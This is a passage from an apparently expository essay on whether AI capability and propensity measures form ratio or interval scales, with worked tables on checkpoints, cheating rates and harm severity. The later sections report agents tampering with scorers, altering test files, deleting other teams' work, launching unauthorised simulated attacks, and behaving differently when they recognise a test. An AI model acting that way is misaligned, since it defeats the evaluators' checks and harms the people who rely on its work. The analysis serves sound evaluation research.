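over all hints that lead the reference machine to the right continuation. P(hint) is the probability that the machine assigns to the hint after reading the sequence so far, and the tokens are the pieces of text it processes in reaching the answer. If the best hint has a probability of 1 in 2⁴⁰ and the machine needs 1,024 tokens, the difficulty is 40 + 10 = 50 bits. A search through hints in order of probability would then take about 2⁵⁰ tokens, and each further bit doubles the search. Nobody can try every hint, so a stronger language model proposes likely ones and the test uses the cheapest that works.

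With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, 51 of the 151 sequences passed all the checks. Twelve language models took the test, and difficulty had a rank correlation of −0.79 with success. A model's ability is the difficulty at which its fitted success rate is 50%. The scale comes from the reference machine, so Hernández-Orallo could check it by changing the machine. If ability in bits is a ratio scale, two machines should give proportional abilities, with no fixed offset between them.

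The table gives some of the abilities in bits, calculated from the published curves.

| Model taking the test | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-reasoning | Qwen3-8B ÷ Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 160 | 239 | 152 | 1.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 151 | 221 | 153 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 nano | 110 | 173 | 107 | 1.58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 121 | 78 | 1.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77 | 125 | 98 | 1.63 |

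Across all twelve models, the abilities measured with any two machines correlated at 0.985 or higher. The best-fitting lines had offsets of +7, +1 and −3 bits, all compatible with zero, and forcing the lines through the origin barely worsened the fit (the largest drop in R² was from 0.990 to 0.988). Abilities measured with Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times those measured with Qwen3-14B, because describing the same sequence takes more bits on the weaker machine. Without the two weakest models, which score near zero on every machine, the correlations were 0.94 to 0.98, and the offsets were less certain but still compatible with zero. Hernández-Orallo calls this only an empirical check on whether a ratio scale is possible, as the study did not set out to establish one.

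There are further reasons for that caution. The hardest sequence measured 190 bits under Qwen3-8B, but at least five of the twelve abilities on that scale are above 190. Those estimates extend a curve past the last data point, for models that still solved most of the hardest items. Every fit also includes twice as many artificial points as there are sequences, all recording guaranteed success at zero bits, and these may help produce the common zero. The three scales share most of their sequences and all of the test-takers' answers. Even the order of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite depends on which machine is used.

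The zero is also doubtful in theory, because Levin's formula counts steps of computation and the definition of a step is a convention. A model with 14 billion parameters performs roughly 28 billion arithmetic operations for each token, so counting operations instead of tokens would add about 35 bits to every difficulty. Abilities of 80 and 160 bits would become 115 and 195. The gap would still be 80 bits, but the second ability would no longer be twice the first.

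Equal gaps in bits may not be equal steps in ability. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate falls from two-thirds to one-third over 61 bits, while Claude Haiku 4.5's does so over 36. For each of the ten stronger models, this fall spans a number of bits equal to 35% to 46% of the model's ability. If this pattern is real, success depends on the ratio of difficulty to ability, and by the standard of conjoint measurement, going from 40 to 80 bits is as large a step as going from 80 to 160. But the artificial points at zero could create the same pattern.

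### Agreement between scales

Hernández-Orallo's check applies a general test. If X and Y are both ratio scales of one quantity, then Y = rX for some positive number r. If they are interval scales, then Y = rX + s. If the relation is curved, then either at least one of the scales does not measure the quantity in equal steps, or one is the multiplicative form of the other and taking logarithms will straighten the curve.

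After this adjustment, the ECI and the time horizon agree, at least roughly. Human completion time and difficulty for AIs do not agree for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Knowing where they disagree lets researchers look at what is peculiar about those tasks.

Agreement between two scales is most informative when they could easily have disagreed. Two thermometers filled with water agree with each other but are both wrong, because they share the same distortion. The ECI and the time horizon could also share a distortion, and Lewis suspects they do in the acceleration of 2024.

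The C-test and the ECI are a better pair to compare, because the C-test's sequence problems are unlike most benchmarks and their difficulties in bits do not come from other models' scores. For the ten models with both measures, ability in bits has a rank correlation of 0.76 with ECI score. The two scales therefore put perhaps a fifth of the pairs of models in opposite orders, and noise could account for many of these. The Pearson correlations, which are sensitive to spacing, were between 0.84 and 0.93 depending on the reference machine. A curved relationship can also produce correlations this high, since the numbers from 1 to 10 have a correlation of 0.97 with their squares. Ten models with this much scatter are too few to distinguish a line from a curve, so the comparison supports a rough common order but does not test whether equal steps on one scale correspond to equal steps on the other.

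## How the axioms could be tested on language models directly

Comparing one scale with another tests for quantitative structure only indirectly, because each scale has its own assumptions. A direct test would take a table of success rates, with models as rows and classes of items as columns, and check whether the order of the rates satisfies the conditions of conjoint measurement, such as double cancellation. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of double cancellation on language model data.

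*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews research that applies psychometric methods to language models. It has sections on reliability, validity and item response theory, but none on conjoint measurement. Perrier recommends conjoint measurement but does not apply it to data.

### The nearest existing studies

*CurveShift* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It uses the Rasch model and METR's time-horizon data to estimate each language model's ability from easy and medium tasks alone. It then tests whether models from a later era do better on hard tasks than that ability predicts. The parameter δ is the extra log-odds of success. If δ were 0.7, a newer model predicted to solve 50% of the hard tasks would solve 67%.

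A nonzero δ would contradict the Rasch model, but it might not contradict additivity. The test compares only two eras, and a two-row table that rises along its rows and columns always has an additive scale, so some other rescaling of the success rates might remove the effect.

*Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) extends the Rasch model differently, by placing models and items on a two-dimensional map and letting the distance between a model and an item affect the chance of success. Two models with the same overall performance can then have different chances on the same item. This is useful for finding interactions, but the method looks for them in the log-odds, so it cannot separate interactions that a rescaling would remove from those that no rescaling could remove.

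A third method does not assume a particular curve. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* finds, for each pair of items, the rising curve of any shape that best predicts success on one from success on the other. Because any rising curve is allowed, the method tests only whether items rank models in the same order. It does not test the cancellation axioms, which software by Benjamin Domingue, one of the paper's authors, checks on human test data. Items with a wrong answer key tend to break this shared order, so a reversal in benchmark data may be due to the marking rather than the models.

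### Repeated trials without memory

In 1968 Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick, who gave classical test theory its standard form, used a thought experiment from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld to explain what it means for one person to have a probability of giving a certain answer. Someone asks a Mr. Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, erases his memory of the question, and asks again, repeating this many times. Mr. Brown's probability of answering favourably is the proportion of his answers that are favourable.

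Psychometricians still rely on this idea. *Bias and precision in true‐score estimation* defines a person's true score by repetitions of this kind. In *Rejoinder*, Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021) call the idea useful but "inaccessible to experimental scrutiny" for human beings, because nobody can rule out the effects of memory and practice.

Evaluators can ask a language model the same question repeatedly without it remembering earlier runs, which nobody can do with Mr. Brown. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) already uses several independent attempts by every model at every question, and the programming benchmark CRUXEval, according to Stanford AIMS Lab, reports success rates from ten attempts. Ten attempts are far too few to test the axioms, because if the true success rate is 50%, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is 16 percentage points.

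With repeated trials, each row in a table of language models can also be a single model, so there is no need to group test-takers by total score. Only the Rasch model fully justifies that grouping.

Evaluators can also space the rows as closely as they like. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and some publish them. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, evaluated between 61 and 94 checkpoints from each of six training runs. Having many checkpoints and finely graded items helps with solvability, because evaluators can search for the matches that the axiom requires and usually get close.

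### Five checkpoints and five lengths

In one possible design, a program writes ten letters in a random order, followed by a list of instructions such as "swap the third and seventh letters". The model must write out the final order. The number of swaps sets the difficulty, and a random guess would almost never be right because ten letters have about 3.6 million possible orders. Five checkpoints from one training run each attempt problems at five difficulty levels.

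The success rates below are invented. They are based on the assumptions that each checkpoint has a fixed chance of getting any one swap right, from 88.7% for checkpoint 1 to 98.0% for checkpoint 5, and that a single wrong swap makes the answer wrong.

| | 4 swaps | 6 swaps | 8 swaps | 12 swaps | 24 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | 62% | 49% | 38% | 24% | 6% |
| Checkpoint 2 | 73% | 62% | 53% | 38% | 15% |
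| Checkpoint 3 | 79% | 70% | 62% | 49% | 24% |
| Checkpoint 4 | 85% | 79% | 73% | 62% | 38% |
| Checkpoint 5 | 92% | 89% | 85% | 79% | 62% |

This table is additive, and we can see why. If q is the chance of getting one swap right and k is the number of swaps, the chance of a right answer is P = q^k. Taking logarithms twice gives

−ln(−ln P) = −ln(−ln q) − ln k.

The right-hand side is a value for the checkpoint minus a value for the length. It has the same form as the Rasch model, with a different curve. The evaluators would not need to know the formula, since the axioms concern only the order of the cells.

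Researchers would check independence first. In every column the rates should rise from checkpoint 1 to checkpoint 5, and in every row they should fall as the problems get longer. Checking this takes 100 comparisons between pairs of cells. Researchers would next check double cancellation in the table's 100 three-by-three subtables, and could then test the longer cancellation conditions with the order-restricted methods that psychologists use.

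The sharpest tests use pairs of cells with equal scores. Checkpoint 1 on 12 swaps and checkpoint 3 on 24 both score 24%. Checkpoint 3 on 4 swaps and checkpoint 5 on 12 both score 79%. If ability and length add, checkpoint 1 on 4 swaps must score the same as checkpoint 5 on 24, and it does, at 62%. Evaluators could arrange any two of these matches by adjusting the lengths or choosing other checkpoints. The third match would then be a prediction, which would fail if either cell scored higher than the other.

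### How many runs it takes

Suppose two cells have true rates of 45% and 50%. With n independent runs in each, the standard error of the difference between them is

√[(0.45 × 0.55 + 0.50 × 0.50) / n] = √(0.4975 / n).

For the gap of 0.05 to equal three standard errors, n must be 9 × 0.4975 / 0.05², or about 1,800. Three is a sensible threshold because the table involves so many comparisons. If 100 pairs of cells were really tied, we would expect about two pairs to differ by at least two standard errors in the wrong direction. Only about one in eight such tables would contain a difference of at least three standard errors in the wrong direction.

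The 25 cells need 45,000 runs in total, at 1,800 runs per cell. This is a small experiment by the standards of the field, since Hofmann and colleagues collected more than 13 million results on single items, although writing out an answer takes more compute than choosing one from a list.

More runs would still help. If the true gap is three standard errors, the observed gap will be at least that large only half the time. To raise that to nine times in ten, the evaluators would need about 3,650 runs per cell. Separating 49% from 50% would take about 45,000 runs per cell, or 1.1 million for the table. The matched cells need this precision because a violation there could be small. Cells that are far apart need few runs, but their order is rarely evidence for or against additivity.

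### What could spoil the table

Each cell is an average, and averaging over dissimilar items can violate an axiom that the individual items satisfy. Suppose that every item obeys the Rasch model. All the items in the first class have difficulty 1, while half the items in the second have difficulty −3 and half have difficulty 5. A language model of ability 0 solves 27% of the first class and 48% of the second. A language model of ability 3 solves 88% and 56%. The first class is harder for the weaker model but easier for the stronger one, which violates independence.

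Generated problems reduce this risk, since those of the same length differ only in their letters and positions. Evaluators can check by running 20 problems of the same length several hundred times each and seeing whether the success rates agree. If they don't, 1,800 runs provide less information than the formula implies. For example, if evaluators ran 60 problems 30 times each, and the problems' underlying success rates had a standard deviation of 20 points, a cell near 50% would have a standard error of 2.8 points, compared with 1.2 points for 1,800 separate problems.

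The wording needs to stay fixed too. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) estimated the difficulty of the same questions in different languages. The rank correlations between languages averaged only about 0.5 on both MGSM (school arithmetic problems) and MMLU (a test of knowledge). Within each language, estimates from separate halves of the models agreed strongly, so noise does not explain the low correlations. A change that keeps the underlying problem the same, such as translation, can therefore change how the items rank by difficulty.

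Results also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each next piece of text. As Ye and colleagues explain, a model that always takes the most probable continuation produces the same text every time. Repeated runs on one problem would all succeed or all fail, as in Guttman's error-free model, and a cell's rate would reflect only how many problems the checkpoint solves. At a higher temperature, the rate also reflects random slips. Each row in the table therefore represents a checkpoint at a particular temperature, and evaluators should repeat the whole table at several temperatures. If the relative sizes of the steps between checkpoints changed, the scale would measure the combination of checkpoint and temperature rather than the checkpoint alone.

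The prompt is also part of the combination. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that the same model scores differently on the same BigCodeBench programming tasks depending on whether they are written as instructions or as code to complete.

Resetting a model erases earlier trials but not its training. If it has memorised the answer to a long problem, that problem is easy for it. Fresh problems avoid this because, even with only four swaps, the program can generate about 15 trillion of them, so a model is very unlikely to have seen a given one before. It may still have practised the method, but that is a legitimate way to acquire the skill.

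Rates near 0% or 100% are hard to tell apart. Separating 99.5% from 99.8% by three standard errors takes about 7,000 runs per cell, and a marking program that wrongly rejected one answer in 500 could lower a measured rate by almost as much as the difference in ability. A short pilot would let the evaluators choose lengths that keep the rates in most cells well away from 0% and 100%.

They must also avoid a table so coarse that it would pass even if ability and difficulty were not additive. If the lengths were 1, 7 and 49 swaps, the weakest checkpoint would do better at each length than the strongest did at the next. No comparison would then set a gain in ability against a gain in difficulty, and the table would pass as long as the checkpoints kept their order. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite the psychologist Paul Meehl's standard that good theories should be "subjected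 to grave danger" by their tests. They recall that researchers once took certain images to explain what a neural network had responded to in a picture, until others obtained similar images from networks with random parameters. A comparable control here would be to simulate tables that are ordered but not additive and count how many pass.

### What a failure would mean

If independence clearly failed, with a later checkpoint better on short problems and an earlier one better on long ones, the two could not be ranked even on this narrow skill, unless some avoidable fault explained the reversal. If independence held but double cancellation failed, the checkpoints could be ranked, but their ability would not combine additively with the number of swaps. That could be because the skill has no equal steps, but there are other explanations.

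Suppose that checkpoint 5 spoils 11% of its answers by using the wrong format, whatever the length of the problem. Its success rate falls from 79% to 70% on 12 swaps, and from 62% to 55% on 24. Checkpoint 5 on 12 swaps now matches checkpoint 3 on 6, and checkpoint 1 on 12 swaps still matches checkpoint 3 on 24. Checkpoint 1 on 6 swaps should therefore match checkpoint 5 on 24, but their rates are 49% and 55%. With 1,800 runs per cell, that difference is 3.7 standard errors, so the evaluators would report a violation. The formatting errors cause this violation, since each checkpoint's chance of getting a swap right is the same as it was in the additive table.

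In this case the evaluators can simply count badly formatted answers separately. (If every checkpoint spoiled the same share of its answers, all the rates would shrink by the same factor and their order would stay the same.) When the cause is less obvious, they could build a new table with a different difficulty factor, perhaps by lengthening the row of letters and keeping the number of swaps fixed. If tables with different factors kept failing after the evaluators had checked for faults of this kind, that would be much stronger evidence that the skill is only ordered than a single failed table.

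### From one skill to general capability

A table that passed a demanding version of the test would be good evidence that skill at tracking swaps is a quantity, at least across those five checkpoints. They share a design and most of their training, so they may fit the axioms more easily than a more varied set of models would. Adding models from other developers would make the test harder. It would then examine measurement invariance, which Sühr and colleagues describe as requiring that test-takers with the same level of a trait have the same chance of answering each item correctly, whichever group they belong to.

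General capability needs more, because arithmetic, programming and swap-tracking could all be quantities without having equal steps in common. Suppose that evaluators build a separate table for each family of tasks and obtain additive values for the same models from each one. If two families reflect one quantity in equal steps, their values must be related like any two interval scales of it:

value in family 2 = r × (value in family 1) + s,

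where r is positive. On a graph with one family along each axis, the models must lie on a straight line. The table below gives invented values for swaps and two possible results for arithmetic.

| | Swaps | Arithmetic, first case | Arithmetic, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Model B | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Model C | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Model D | 4 | 11 | 19 |

In the first case, the step from C to D is twice the step from B to C in both families, so the ratio does not depend on the family. In the second case, it is twice as large for swaps and four times as large for arithmetic. The models have the same order in both families, but the size of the step in general capability depends on which family is chosen. The correlation between swaps and the second set of arithmetic values is still 0.96, so it would not reveal the disagreement.

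Testing additivity on a single table that mixes the families would be a mistake. If r were 2, as in the first case, a step between models would be twice as large on arithmetic as on swaps, and the mixed table could violate independence even if exactly the same steps were equal in every family.

If the points scattered on both sides of the line by more than the errors in the values, some models would be better at one family than their skill at the other predicted. Where this reversed the models' order, there would be no single ranking to turn into a scale. A smooth curve would leave the ranking intact, but it would not prove that general capability is only ordered, since one family might respond to it unevenly, as a water thermometer does to temperature.

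The ECI already assumes the straight line, since its formula requires the log-odds of success on any two benchmarks to be linearly related across models. Hofmann and colleagues give a small reason to doubt this. They got worse results when they fitted one ability scale to six benchmarks together than when they fitted a separate scale to each. But they were looking for a practical way to evaluate language models, and their statistical models allowed items to have different slopes, so this was not a test of the condition.

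If two families fell on a line, that would support a common scale for those two skills, and each further family that did so would extend it. The families would have to be as different from each other as possible, because two kinds of puzzle that both involve following instructions step by step might agree for that reason alone. This requirement is hard to meet in practice. A program can generate swaps, sums and small pieces of code at any difficulty and mark the answers without error, but nobody has a program that does the same for legal advice or research plans.

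## Behavioural tests: is the propensity to misbehave a quantity?

A capability test records whether a model succeeds at a task, while a propensity test records whether it does something it shouldn't, such as cheating, when given the chance. Ye and colleagues describe a similar division in psychology, where cognitive tests score how well people perform and personality tests record how they typically behave.

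Reports of misbehaviour often conflate how often a model misbehaves, how strong its tendency to do so is, and how much harm results. Suppose Agent A alters a test file in 10% of its runs so that a faulty program appears to pass, and Agent B deletes a colleague's work in 1% of its runs. A misbehaves more often, but B probably does more harm. We can't tell which has the stronger tendency without knowing what incentive each had to misbehave, since A may have faced impossible tasks while B had almost no incentive.

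### What a cheating rate counts

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It gives cheating rates for 20 models, defined as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the high end, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

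Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about 78 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra in these scenarios, and this ratio is meaningful because a rate has a true zero. But the ratio depends on which scenarios are included, so it does not show that Gemini 3.8 Flash is 78 times as prone to cheat. If Gray Swan added 25 scenarios in which every model always cheated, the two rates would become 81.4% and 50.4%, and the ratio would fall to 1.6 without any change in either model.

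The ratio also depends on what one counts. Astra avoided cheating in 99.2% of runs and Flash in 37.2%, so by that count Astra is 2.7 times as honest. For a job made up of five independent tasks, each with the model's average risk of cheating, the chance of at least one cheat would be 3.9% for Astra and 99.3% for Flash, a ratio of 25.

Even the question of which of two gaps is larger has no fixed answer.

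| Measure of the gap | GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) to Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) | Grok 4.7 (50.9%) to Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 7.2 | 11.9 |
| Difference in odds | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Difference in log-odds | 2.38 | 0.49 |

The gap between Grok and Flash is 1.7 times the gap between Astra and Neon in percentage points, and about eight times in odds. In log-odds, the gap between Astra and Neon is nearly five times the gap between Grok and Flash. All three measures rank the four models in the same order, and the rates alone give no reason to prefer one of them as a measure of tendency.

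An average also hides where the cheating happened. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24, or if it cheated in 0.8% of its runs on every scenario. An engineer could fix a single weak spot, but a slight tendency to cheat everywhere might get worse under stronger temptation. For the same reason, a rate of zero would show only that these scenarios had not brought out a tendency to cheat, not that the model had none.

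Changing the mix of scenarios could reverse which of two models misbehaves more often. Suppose that, when given the opportunity, Model A tampers with the scorer in 2% of runs and crosses a boundary in 30%, while Model B's rates are 10% and 15%. If the two kinds of scenario are equally common, A's overall rate is 16% and B's is 12.5%. If four-fifths of the scenarios involve the scorer, A's overall rate is 7.6% and B's is 11%.

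Other tests suggest that this is a practical concern. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulated cybersecurity tests more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra is an earlier version of the model that came out best in Gray Swan's cheating test, so the two results don't contradict each other. But they show why a newer model's low cheating rate isn't enough to judge its behaviour in general. Faisal adds that Google's newest Gemini models, which did worse than OpenAI's on cheating, were among the strongest at resisting hidden instructions in the material they read.

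Sampling error makes the ratios even less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so Flash's rate could be 8 to 52 times as high. GPT-6.2 Sol's rate was 1.1%, and separating it from Astra's by three standard errors would take about 19,000 independent runs of each model.

Measured cheating rates also depend on how much of the cheating evaluators detect. AISI used a language model to search for cheating in its own evaluations and advises readers to treat the resulting rates as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, describes its counts as what its tool detected and makes no absolute claim about any model's behaviour. If a monitor missed the same share of every model's cheats, the ratios between the models' rates would still be correct. But if two models both cheated in 10% of runs, and the monitor caught 90% of one's cheats and 30% of the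 other's, they would appear to cheat in 9% and 3% of runs.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids much of this problem by building shortcuts into programming tasks so that a program can reliably detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count more trustworthy, but the rate still depends on which shortcuts the designers chose.

### From a rate to a tendency

An item response model might separate a model's tendency to cheat from the temptation in each scenario, as it separates ability from difficulty, so that the estimate no longer depended on the mix of scenarios. The situation can have a large effect. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the shared record of teammates' work was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, compared with 94% of agents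 who had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. That is a 32-fold rise in the odds, larger than the 19-fold difference between Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash in Gray Swan's scenarios.

Such a swing is compatible with the quantity hypothesis. Independence fails only if changing the situation reverses the order of the models. Vaid's overall percentages can't show whether any pair changed places, because they combine all six models. Large context effects do, however, make it harder to say what a model's tendency is. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* found that results on just four scenarios were highly sensitive to changes in the prompt, and Ye and colleagues warn that such sensitivity casts doubt on the usual assumption that traits are stable.

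The most developed item response model for propensities starts from a different problem, which is that having more of a tendency is not always better or always worse. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of choosing between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best, but a very cautious model would take the $10 and a reckless one would gamble on the $500.

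They therefore give each item a lower limit l and an upper limit u, with an ideal band between them. If θ is the model's position on the trait, its chance of choosing correctly is

P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)),

where σ is the logistic curve, a is the slope, and A is a constant that makes P equal 1 in the middle of the band. The first curve penalises too little of the trait and the second penalises too much. In the payoff example, the limits are −3 and 1 on a scale of risk aversion. With a slope of 1.65, a model at −1 always succeeds, a model at either limit succeeds 54% of the time, and a model two units outside the band succeeds 4% of the time.

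If too little of a trait can never cause failure, the lower limit disappears and the formula becomes an ordinary item response curve. Cheating probably fits this simpler case, since no honest task requires any. But a strong aversion to shortcuts could still be harmful if it led a model to refuse legitimate ones.

A hill-shaped success curve violates independence even when the trait is a quantity. Suppose models do best on one item when their appetite for risk is between −3 and 0, and on another when it is between 0 and 3. A model at −1 will do better than a model at 1 on the first item and worse on the second. To test the axioms, evaluators would have to record how often each model took the gamble rather than how often it succeeded, because the rate of gambling should rise steadily with appetite for risk.

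Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested their formula on twelve language models and four traits: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and ultracrepidarianism (the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about). They wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions for each trait and kept them easy so that lack of ability would rarely explain a wrong answer. GPT-4.1 used a written rubric to set the limits of each question's band. The researchers used system prompts to push each model to seven levels of each trait, from −3 to +3, and estimated θ from its answers.

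The estimates followed the prompts well, with a correlation of at least 0.9 between prompted and estimated levels in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and trait. Introversion was the main exception, with a correlation of 0.60 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for a small Qwen model. The researchers also trained a program to predict which questions a model would answer correctly, with and without information about the traits each question called on. On benchmarks the program had not seen, this information improved the predictions for ten of the twelve models. The average gain was 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On new questions from familiar benchmarks, the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance.

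These results are fair evidence that the estimates track something in the models' behaviour, but little evidence that the steps between them are equal. The seven prompted levels are only ordered. Their wording doesn't guarantee that the push from +1 to +2 is as strong as the push from +2 to +3, so a high correlation with those numbers can't confirm the spacing of the estimates. The spacing also depends on an assumed curve, as it does in the Rasch model.

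*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the rubrics to 28 traits, including the need for power and Machiavellianism but not cheating. Its definitions usefully order biases by the incentive needed to override them, much as conjoint measurement compares abilities by the difficulty they make up for. A moderate incentive is enough to override a mild bias, only extremely high stakes can override a strong one, and nothing overrides an extreme one.

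But the rubrics leave much room for disagreement. One language model wrote questions to fit particular bands, and another judged the bands without seeing the intended answer. They agreed exactly on 30.5% of 8,374 questions and were within one level at both ends of the band on 83.2%. On a seven-level scale, an error of one level is substantial. Romero and colleagues present this as a consistency check, and they have not yet used the battery to estimate any AI system's propensity.

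### How bad the act is

A cheating rate gives altering a test file the same weight as causing the loss of another team's work. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that the consequences could grow even if the rate stayed constant, because more capable models might find cheats that do more damage and are harder to detect.

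Researchers usually record severity in ordered categories. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* describes test scenarios with five levels of harm, the lowest being harm so small that hardly anyone would complain. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* sorts 3,607 user-reported incidents into four levels. A language model assigned the labels, and nobody has verified the incidents, but the counts show how much a measure of overall severity depends on the numbers assigned to the levels.

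| Harm level | Incidents | Evenly spaced scores | Tenfold scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible (no real damage) | 1,468 | 0 | 0 |
| Minor (recoverable loss) | 1,373 | 1 | 1 |
| Significant (real cost to recover) | 618 | 2 | 10 |
| Severe (irreversible or critical) | 121 | 3 | 100 |
| Severe incidents' share of total harm | | 12% | 62% |

Both sets of scores preserve the order of the categories. With evenly spaced scores, someone trying to reduce total harm would concentrate on minor and significant incidents, but with tenfold scores, the 121 severe incidents would matter most.

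The same problem affects expected harm, which is the probability of an incident multiplied by its severity. Agent A altered a test file in 10% of runs, and Agent B deleted a colleague's work in 1%. If the severities are 1 and 5, A's expected harm is 0.10 and B's is 0.05. If they are 1 and 15, B's rises to 0.15, and B becomes the more dangerous agent. Both pairs of severities rank the deletion as worse, so that ranking alone isn't enough to determine which agent is more dangerous.

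An interval scale would not be enough either. It permits us to add 10 to both of the last severities, making them 11 and 25. A's expected harm is then 1.10 and B's is 0.25, so A is worse again. This happens because multiplying probability by severity treats runs in which nothing bad happened as having a severity of zero. If we also move "no harm" up to 10 and include those runs, the averages are 10.10 for A and 10.15 for B, so B is worse, as it was before we added 10. To use the simple product, we therefore need a ratio scale, on which no harm is zero and differences in harm are comparable.

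Some harms have natural units of this kind, such as hours of lost work, money or deaths. These units help people who build quantitative risk models for advanced AI, the subject of *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). But they don't determine how many hours of lost work are as bad as one leaked medical record, so any total that includes both requires a judgement about how bad each is relative to the other.

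Agreement between raters does not establish such a scale. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, asked nine main language models to rate 5,990 social media comments for hatefulness, using ten survey items on matters such as insult, violence and genocide. Nine of the items had five possible responses, and the tenth had three. They fitted a version of the Rasch model in which the log-odds of choosing one response over the next lower one are

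θ − δ − α − τ,

where θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ is the difficulty of the item, α is the strictness of the rater, and τ is the threshold for that response. On a well-functioning item, each threshold is higher than the one before. The thresholds rose in order for four items, including respect and humiliation, but those for dehumanisation, violence and genocide had no overall order.

Suppose an item has three responses, with a threshold of 1 for the second and −1 for the third. For a comment midway between the thresholds, the chances of the three responses are 42%, 16% and 42%. The middle response is not the most likely for any comment, so it does not mark a separate stage of hatefulness. Raters could still agree because they all tend to jump from the lowest response to the highest. Sachdeva and Boudol found that the violence item had thresholds out of order but rater agreement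 of 0.758, where 1 is perfect.

The language models' scale and one derived from human ratings put comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.916. But the models' scale placed dehumanisation, violence and genocide much further apart than the human one did.

The study is about hateful comments, so it applies to scales of AI harm only by analogy. It gives a reason to check whether "significant" is really a step between "minor" and "severe", even when every rater assigns the labels consistently. The differences at the upper end are more worrying for estimates of expected harm, because a few very severe incidents can account for most of the total.

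### Trading incentive against detection

Evaluators could test for a quantitative tendency more directly by varying how much an agent gains from cheating and how likely it is to be caught. For example, they could give an agent a programming task with a built-in shortcut of the kind Efroni uses and instruct it not to take the shortcut. They would vary how many hours of work the shortcut would save and what share of submissions they tell the agent a reviewer will inspect. They would not need to assign numbers to either factor in advance.

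Here are invented cheating rates for one model.

| | 50% inspected | 10% inspected | 1% inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak incentive | 3% | 8% | 21% |
| Medium incentive | 8% | 18% | 43% |
| Strong incentive | 21% | 43% | 71% |

The evaluators adjust the incentives until a medium incentive with 50% inspection produces as much cheating as a weak one with 10%, and a strong incentive with 10% inspection produces as much as a medium one with 1%. If the effects of incentive and inspection add on some scale, a strong incentive with 50% inspection must then produce as much cheating as a weak one with 1%. In this example both cheating rates are 21%, but real results could differ.

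Vaid's experiments varied something close to the chance of being caught by changing only the label on a teammate's cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, and most copied one labelled as rejected. Two labels could reveal a reversal between models, but testing additivity requires at least three levels of each factor. The influence also lasted. When agents moved on to a new problem with an empty shared record, the cheating rate was 70% among those who had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% among those whose earlier record had been empty. Evaluators would therefore need to start every run in the table fresh, which they can do with a language model.

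A table for one model can show only how incentive and inspection combine. To test whether models differ in propensity by measurable amounts, evaluators would repeat the experiment with several models and treat the model as a third factor. If Model B cheated as often under a medium incentive as Model A did under a strong one, at every level of inspection, the gap between their propensities would equal the step from a medium to a strong incentive. With three factors, independence must also hold for pairs of factors. The combinations of model and incentive must fall in the same order at every level of inspection, and likewise for the other pairs. The Thomsen condition then follows from Luce and Suppes's result about three or more factors, so it needs no separate test.

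A model that recognises tests would spoil this design. A large reward for cheating with almost no inspection might look like a test of honesty. Suppose the model in the table recognises 80% of the runs with a strong incentive and 1% inspection as tests, never cheats in those runs, and behaves as before everywhere else. Its cheating rate in that cell falls from 71% to 14%. A strong incentive then produces less cheating than a weak one at 1% inspection, but still produces more at 50%. The order of the incentives depends on the level of inspection, so independence fails.

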